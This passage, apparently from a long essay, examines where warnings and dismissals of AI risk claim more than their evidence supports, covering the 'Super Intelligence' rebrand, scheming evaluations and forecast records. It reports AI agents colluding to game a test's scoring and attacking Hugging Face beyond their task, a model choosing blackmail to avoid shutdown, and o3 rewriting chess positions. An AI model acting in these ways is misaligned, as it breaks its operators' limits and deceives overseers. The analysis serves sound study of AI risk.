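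The order applies the existing legal definition of AI to "Super Intelligence", so the new term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Shackel's method of substituting the definition for the word works well here, because a spam filter meets this definition. Lawyers at the firm Wiley explain in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. They also expect problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and company compliance programmes. Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Inside the Suits'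 *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November.

The White House justified the name with a much larger claim, that AI's capabilities have outgrown the word "artificial" and increasingly represent a new era. In early December Trump told reporters, "It's not artificial, it's super," and "Sometimes it might be too super." This fits LaCroix and colleagues' definition better than most of their own examples do, because officials use a word with a grand public meaning and can fall back on a modest legal one. The officials have at least published their definition, but few people who read "Super Intelligence" on a government website will look it up.

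The name benefits anyone promoting the technology. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Trump signed the order "amid calls to rein in its development". The change also blurs the word people need when they want to restrict only the most powerful systems. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the executive branch's sense of the word, that ban would also cover spam filters. Nobody has shown that Trump wanted this confusion, but it was foreseeable.

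Others have refused the word or used it unevenly. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that approach or reach superintelligence, which would restore the distinction. The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Giella found that the department's page on its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" still used "AI" four times further down, and that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names.

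### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that rival executives were objecting to the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. The headline was about "surrendering human free will". Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do".

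Handing a decision to AI can mean letting a machine drive a car or letting it govern a country. The Amodei remarks that Mills collects fall at several points between the two. Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He predicted that AI systems might lead scientific research and give orders to humans. He argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In his 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps following human values. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

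Only the last of the four proposals comes close to government by machine, and Amodei offered it as one possible future. The remark about weapons is conditional, and the one about research is a forecast. The record supports the modest claim that he favours handing AI some important decisions and thinks it may take on others. It doesn't support the Axios headline's suggestion that he wants people to give up free will. Mills did include Anthropic's reply that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by the report.

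*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task. He opposes handing government to AI, but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, some of which concern harder cases where his position is less clear. A hospital that lets a machine decide which patient gets the last intensive care bed has automated a task, but it has also let the machine settle a question of public policy. A society could hand over many such decisions without ever voting to be governed by machines.

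Both sides had something to gain from the term "free will", which makes a stronger headline than "some decision-making power". For Amodei, whose company had gone public the week before, an absurd accusation was easier to reject than a list of his own remarks. His rivals could present themselves as defenders of humanity against a competitor they didn't name.

### Agreeing on a word

Amodei made this last complaint himself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed. The slogans hide very little disagreement about government. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called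 a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's view. But the slogans leave open which decisions people should keep. Amodei has partly answered that question by saying he would slow or stop some uses of AI if they threatened severe job losses, or if AI were building its successors without adequate human supervision. A company that says only that humans must stay in control has not told a regulator which products it would hold back.

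Vague terms have also been useful in the field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop. Researchers who disagreed about whether to build machines from logical rules or train them on data later shared the label, so they could share funding and conferences without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The people who signed the 2023 extinction statement similarly did not need to agree on how likely extinction was to ask governments to pay attention. But when a government asks what to do, a signatory who wants more research and one who wants a ban will give different answers, and the statement doesn't help the government choose between them.

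## Where warnings about AI claim more than their evidence shows

### The 2023 extinction statement

Other people soon read the 2023 statement as a larger claim than it was. The signatories had said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not compare the size of these risks. A government can give priority to two dangers while believing that one is a hundred times more likely than the other.

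The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the statement it announced. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* makes the same change. The nonprofit that had collected signatures for the statement inflated it before journalists did, though people usually blame journalists for inflated headlines.

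The organisers also had a more modest purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their explanation that experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Stakes are what people could lose, not how likely they are to lose it. Hendrycks also sent journalists a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", which, according to Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023), included people using AI to make bioweapons. People worried about terrorists and people worried about runaway machines could therefore sign the same statement.

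At least one signatory thought the statement was milder than the headlines suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog a few days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously without panic, and had understood the statement to say the same. But the statement does include the word "extinction", so journalists were not solely responsible for the headlines that surprised him.

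In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in scholarly journals too. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their review does not cover later evidence. They also overstate a point themselves when they credit Marc Andreessen, whom they call a "tech accelerationist", with helping to move the "AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policy.

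### Extinction and disempowerment

*Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the statement online, expresses the hope that the statement would bring "AI x-risk" into mainstream debate. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes outcomes other than extinction. A speaker who uses "x-risk" and "extinction" interchangeably can offer evidence for one and leave the audience believing in the other.

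*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that by 2070, companies will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that agents with the right aims will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. Some agents with the wrong aims will then seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. None of these steps requires anyone to die, so a speaker who cites the argument as proof that AI will kill everyone has added a step and needs evidence for it.

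Speakers can also retreat from a strong claim to a weaker one when challenged. Suppose a campaigner tells a meeting that AI will kill everyone, and someone asks why machines that already controlled the world would bother. She answers that losing control of the future would also be an existential catastrophe. That may be true, but it is a different claim, and if her leaflet next week warns of extinction again, she has returned to the first claim without answering the question.

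Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave separate probabilities for several bad outcomes in his 2023 post *My views on “doom”*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, and the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. A journalist could quote any of the three as Christiano's "probability of doom".

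A sceptic who rebuts the claim that AI could cause human extinction still has to answer the claim that it could disempower people, because many of the same arguments support both. But people who warn of disempowerment cannot assume that their audience fears it as much as death. The word covers both tyranny by machines and comfortable dependence on them, and some people would accept the dependence.

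### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for existential risk from AI contains an equivocation. They reduce the case to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

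Müller and Cannon accept both the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim requires general intelligence, the all-round ability that people have, because a machine that can only play Go won't escape human control, however well it plays. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. People can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't important. Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be able to reflect on its goals at least that well.

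Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. In the usual warnings, such a machine may work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it never seems to conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine clever enough to have the first kind of thought would not also have the second.

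Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider all of those thoughts, but it judges them by the goal it already has. If a paperclip-making machine wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can compare the two only by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better. It would switch only in unusual cases, for instance if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did.

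Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical doctrines were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them must act on them. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

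The charge of equivocation works against some speakers, but not against every version of the argument. Anyone who introduces superintelligence as a mind like ours but far better, and then describes a machine that cannot question a silly goal, has to explain the difference. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's wording leaves room for a machine that reflects and keeps the goal it started with, just as plenty of intelligent people know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Müller and Cannon write in their conclusion that they "could well be wrong somewhere".

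Häggström acknowledges that his argument establishes only that the risk is not zero. His estimate of around 10% over the next hundred years rests on a longer argument in one of his books. He tells readers that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small" and that he doesn't mean it that way, so they can see which claim the paper supports.

### From possible to probable

The orthogonality thesis is about which kinds of mind are possible, but audiences want to know which kind companies will probably build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes a motte-and-bailey in which writers defend the theoretical possibility that an intelligent machine might not care about morality, then make a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

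Instrumental convergence usually connects the two. This is the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would all seek them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists instrumental convergence and orthogonality as the two theses on which such views often rest. Müller and Cannon discuss instrumental convergence but leave it out of their two premises. Thorstad finds that the name covers three claims of very different strength, and explains them by comparison with money.

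| Claim about AI | The same claim about people and money |
|---|---|
| Power would help many kinds of AI system reach their goals | Money would help most people reach their goals |
| Many AI systems will seek some power | Most people seek some money, for instance by wanting to be paid |
| Many AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently | Many people would rob banks, or try to rule the world |

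Bostrom claims that some resources would help agents achieve many different goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. That word is his only link between the two claims. A forecast of catastrophe needs a third claim, that AI systems would pursue these resources to a catastrophic degree, and the evidence for the first two does not establish it. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law.

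Thorstad also argues that capable AI systems are unlikely to have such extreme goals. Many known failures involve simple programs, such as one that learned to put a bucket over its head so it could not see unwatered tomatoes. Language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and explained why. But one sensible answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent would act with tools and a score to improve.

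A month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the agents knew this was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway. Understanding the limit did not stop them from crossing it, which weakens Thorstad's reassurance. But cheating on a test falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, so his main objection still stands.

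*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", arguing that intelligence and values evolved together in living things. That conclusion also requires an argument that the two would develop together in AI systems, which are trained by companies and don't evolve through survival.

### Tests of scheming

AI researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scientists and journalists were enthralled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, analysed them statistically, and found that the researchers had been unconsciously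 prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar faults in the scheming research of 2024 and 2025. They say it relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in terms of human motives. They give the story that GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA and lied about having impaired vision as an example of an anecdote exaggerated in retelling. People who repeat it usually leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

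Some tests for scheming cannot distinguish it from obedience. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers concluded that governments must recognise the problem of models hiding their abilities, but models that were only following instructions would behave the same way. Other tests give a model two conflicting goals and a sinister story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, such as a choice between two desserts, where nobody would interpret wavering as a threat.

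The critics accept some findings, including that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. The figure for DeepSeek's R1 was 8%, and the study defined a "hack" loosely enough to include moves that were merely unexpected. The critics say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

In the most famous test, from 2025, Anthropic researchers built a fictional scenario in which blackmail could save a model from being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes a headline that followed, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and notes that most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said that they closed off other options one by one and wanted a demonstration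 "as shockingly harmful as possible". His colleague Evan Hubinger replied to critics that the researchers had always put the artificial setting "front-and-centre", so they did not deserve the blame for misreadings.

Hubinger has a point about the published study, which supports the modest claim that a model may choose blackmail when researchers leave it few alternatives. The headline presents this as something AI systems generally do. Still, researchers who design a demonstration to shock can foresee that people will repeat the result without mentioning the conditions.

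### What the incidents of July 2026 changed

By the summer of 2026, there was evidence that did not depend on an invented story. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, their most common reason was to learn how the test calculated scores so that they could trick it. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

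The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Investigators could count the participants across about 1,300 transcripts instead of relying on one striking conversation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The claim that AI agents sometimes break out of their limits unprompted, and cooperate to do it, is therefore no longer an overgeneralization.

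Kokotajlo pointed out that the models involved had apparently had some alignment training and earned reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. Constructed tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous, which complicates the criticism of them.

The investigation covered only one week of the agents' behaviour and excluded, among other things, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which is hardly typical of how people use AI. Greenblatt describes large-scale cheating but no plan to seize power.

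Retellings soon went beyond what the investigation found. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) advertises an explanation of "why 700 AI agents committed a felony", though its main text says more carefully, "If they were human, it'd have been multiple felonies". It also says that none of the agents warned a human, whereas METR found only that its transcripts contained no evidence that any had tried. A retelling can also understate the findings. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that roughly 700 agents found a way to communicate, but that is the number that joined the attack. A larger number used the message board.

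Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that events had moved from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls METR's findings "exactly what has been predicted". Both are fair comments on predictions that AI agents would break rules to get a better score, but predictions that AI will take over the world remain untested.

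A post for Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Greenblatt works, goes further, warning that, as things stand, the same kind of misalignment will "launch recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. One reader praised the piece but objected to "the evidentiary jump from this incident to eventual takeover". The objection is sound, because supporting that jump requires evidence about how misalignment changes as systems improve and whether people would catch it.

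Senators titled their hearing on AI agent incidents "Rogue AI". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter asked for "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". METR, where he is president, grades incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and on what it did to avoid detection (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). With both grades, a speaker can say that an agent went far out of bounds but hid very little, a distinction the word "rogue" cannot express.

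### Trends turned into dates

METR also produced the trend that many forecasts start from. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. They then estimated how long people take on tasks that each AI model completes successfully half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Summerfield and colleagues, though careful elsewhere, describe this measure as the "length of task that can be autonomously pursued", which leaves out the 50% success rate.

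The METR researchers cautioned that the human time measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. They also noted that the tasks were tidier than most real jobs, the margins of error were wide, and the trend could speed up or slow down. They projected that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

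A date projected from the trend in task length depends heavily on the doubling time. In early 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about one hour half the time. Reaching tasks of a working month, roughly 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months, until mid-2029. At four months, a pace that some forecasters inferred from the newest models, it takes 30 months, until the autumn of 2027. Dependable performance would take longer in both cases, because these dates are for succeeding only half the time.

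In this case the slower assumption was wrong. Doubling every seven months would have raised the one-hour mark to between four and five hours by June 2026, when METR reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Completing some long tasks is a lower bar than completing half of them, but progress was still plainly faster than the old trend.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, turned expectations like these into a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They explained that 2027 was roughly their most likely single year and that their median, the date by which they saw an even chance, was later. The most likely year can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that something happens before 2027, 20% that it happens in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the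 rest spread thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of it, and the median is 2029.

A reader who knows only the title will not make that distinction, and the title drew much more attention to the scenario than a probability curve would have. By that measure the title is strategically ambiguous, even though the authors published the explanation. They have also revised their dates in public. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and his team's updated model put fully automated coding in the early 2030s. In September 2026 he told the Senate he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028" for automating the whole research process. The estimate moved later and then earlier, as one would expect of people who respond to evidence. They would be sliding between claims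 if they used 2027 to frighten an audience and mentioned the median only when challenged.

### Sweeping claims made openly

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the full claim in their title. They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, that training will not reliably instil the aims the makers want, and that a superintelligence with other aims would use up what people need to live. They conclude that almost any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, which is stronger than the strongest claim in Thorstad's analysis. The July incidents support their point about training, but no one has observed a superintelligence, so their near-certainty about the rest depends on reasoning.

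In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents in July did try to game the grading, so the incident is good evidence for that part of his case. Whether such behaviour will grow into a takeover within three years is a separate question, and he stated his forecast openly instead of falling back on the smaller claim.

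He did not say what probability he meant by "high". If no takeover has happened by November 2029, listeners who took the word to mean 80% will have good reason to think he was wrong. Those who took it to mean 20% will have learned much less, because on their reading he already thought a takeover was unlikely.

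## Where dismissals of AI risk claim more than their evidence shows

### From "unproven" to "safe"

People who dismiss AI risk also overstate their evidence, for example by treating a lack of proof that AI is dangerous as proof that it is safe. The investor Marc Andreessen, who now sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, does this in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He promised that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it." He argued that AI is code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called the warnings unscientific, asking, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?"

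He made a similar case on Lex Fridman's podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind the views of Fridman's guests, including premises that the guests left unstated. In their reconstruction, Andreessen reasons roughly as follows:

1. Arguments for existential risk from AI make no testable predictions.
2. Claims without testable predictions are speculation and not science.
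3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine a machine that can destroy the world and yet follows its rules blindly.
5. So the arguments are unfounded speculation.

Koçak and her colleagues did not judge whether the premises are true. Step 4 is weak, because a machine can be very good at reaching a goal that people find stupid, as Häggström argued about the paperclip maker. Step 1 is partly wrong. The same study reconstructs Yudkowsky's argument, in which an AI system finds security holes, uses them to reach unmonitored computers, and conceals its escape. People can observe whether AI systems exploit security holes without being told to, and in July 2026 AI systems did so. Nobody can safely test the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the system kills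 everyone, so Andreessen has a point about that step. But his own forecast, "AI will not destroy the world", has the same defect, since only the end of the world could falsify it.

Even if all five steps were sound, they would show only that other people's arguments are bad. A doctor can't tell patients that a new drug doesn't damage the liver just because no one has shown that it does. To get from "unfounded" to "will not", Andreessen needs the toaster argument, which depends on what "goals" means. A chess program can capture your queen without having desires. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen's description of AI also changes with his purpose. Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" when he lists the benefits, but describes AI as only mathematics and code when he discusses the dangers.

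People who demand proof may also misunderstand what the argument is about. Koçak and colleagues compared 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk to find the underlying disagreements. About 40% of these concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, and only 19% current facts. The percentages are rough because the sample covers only one podcast's guests and models sorted the disagreements. Still, forecasts rarely come with the present-day proof that some people ask for.

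### How low the bar should be

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) answers the demand for proof with a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Who has to prove what depends on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency doctors admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be far worse. Criminal courts instead put the burden of proof on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

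The philosopher Price uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers later said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

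Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that a technology that might kill everyone should be no riskier than commercial flying, which he estimates has one serious accident per 10 million flights. With eight billion people at stake, that risk still amounts to 800 expected deaths. A 1 in 10,000 risk from AI amounts to 800,000, so even someone who is 99.99% sure that nothing will happen has a good reason to want someone to study the problem.

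One objection is that anyone could then justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who threatens astronomical harm unless you hand over your wallet. Price replies that decision makers should rely on experts, whose probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is only a partial answer, because the experts disagree. LeCun, who has as much standing in the field as Bengio, put the risk near that of an asteroid strike. Price argues more convincingly that *Nature*, whose editors dismissed the warnings in 2023 as "fearmongering", could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

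Under his rule, people should take a risk seriously, which can mean paying for research or inspecting laboratories. The rule doesn't show that the disaster is likely or justify every precaution, because precautions can do harm too. Andreessen thinks AI will help cure diseases. If he is right, a long delay would also kill people, and a careful regulator would have to weigh those deaths.

### From "this model fails" to "machines cannot"

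In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. They compared these models with ordinary versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on increasingly large puzzles that involved moving disks, checkers or blocks, or getting a group across a river. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better, using less text. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, and the researchers concluded that reasoning models "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations".

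Critics replied within weeks in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. In the disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks take 32,767. If each move takes ten tokens, or chunks of text, to write down, the full solution requires about 330,000 tokens, which is more than the models of the time could write in one answer. A person who knew the method perfectly would probably not get through 32,767 moves on paper either. The critics also found that some of the puzzles had no solution, so failing them showed nothing about a model's abilities.

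The critics also overreached. A ten-disk solution fits easily into one answer, so the length limit cannot explain a failure at that size. They ended by writing that the question "isn't whether LRMs can reason" (LRMs are large reasoning models), but a flawed test of an ability doesn't show that the ability exists. Their acknowledgements thank the AI model Claude Opus "for doing the bulk of the writing", so the reply was itself a small piece of evidence in the argument.

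The Apple experiment supports the claim that particular models failed particular puzzles above a certain size. Calling that limitation "fundamental" implies that no amount of further training would help, which a test of the models available in one year cannot show. Other sceptics had less evidence. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) calls the evidence of progress towards AGI "flimsy" and criticises the field for trusting anecdotes over studies. But Salvaggio bases his own view that the technology is "hopelessly stupid" on his experience as an artist who works with its glitches.

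### How the forecasts turned out

A year later, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and the superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, had expected much less progress than there was. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers should have taken "in six months" to mean six to 18 months. He acknowledges his own errors, which also tended to underestimate progress. He has a stake in the question because he argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

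Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts in one survey were close to the results on most tests, with one large underestimate. The forecasts that warned of very fast change overestimated its speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August had come true. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked the predictions of one of the most widely cited sceptics against company accounts.

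| Forecast | What happened | Who checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd | Too slow |
| AI will score 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI | Too slow |
| AI will score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI | About right |
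| AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Hinton) | It did not | AI Forecast Ledger | Too fast |
| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | It was not | AI Forecast Ledger | Too fast |
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (Zitron, November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 | Luu | Wrong |

Sceptics were right that the boldest dates were too early and that AI would change people's jobs more slowly than its makers had said. The ledger also lists two forecasts for 2025 as misses: Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Amodei's forecast was more early than wrong, at least inside his own company, where Claude was writing more than 90% of the code by September 2026. Sceptics who said that the systems themselves would soon stop improving did much worse. Luu, who had earlier found that famous futurists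 were usually wrong too, sensibly suggests that people who call something impossible when it is already happening are probably mistaken.

A missed forecast on one subject is weak evidence about another. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses Hinton's mistake about radiologists to argue against "AI doomerism" in general. The mistake is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates, and perhaps his sense of how hospitals work, but whether AI could escape human control doesn't depend on how many radiologists have jobs. The same caution applies to readers alarmed by Todd's scorecard, because solving mathematics problems sooner than expected doesn't by itself make a system more likely to kill people.

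### From "may distract" to "only a distraction"

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Some also treat this as a reason to think the danger of extinction isn't real. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises asked for serious discussion of "actual risks", a phrase that assumes, without argument, which risks are actual.

Swoboda and colleagues collected the most common press objections to claims that AI poses an existential risk, and rebuilt three of them as formal arguments. Their Distraction Argument starts from the premise that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets company executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The argument concludes that such talk therefore distracts from today's harms.

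Swoboda and his colleagues doubt nearly every link in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI did multiply almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives had plenty of influence over policy before anyone mentioned extinction, and in industries such as tobacco they normally used it to play risks down. Politicians did not abandon present harms either. In September 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. People can also pay attention to both kinds of risk at once, though Swoboda and his colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs.

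The paper rightly concludes that the Distraction Argument lacks empirical support, but it doesn't show that the argument is false. Attention to present harms was already growing, but it might have grown more if the extinction statement had never appeared. Researchers have run experiments on readers, but these can't show how the politics of 2023 would have gone without the statement. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, so readers have reason to check the paper's reasoning, though it mostly holds up. Extinction talk may still take some attention from other problems. The claim that it is only a distraction needs separate evidence that the risk is negligible, and the Distraction Argument contains none.

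### Human failings and the off switch

Proponents of what Swoboda and his colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty hold that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice. They conclude that, because there are already good reasons to guard against these failings, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or machine takeovers.

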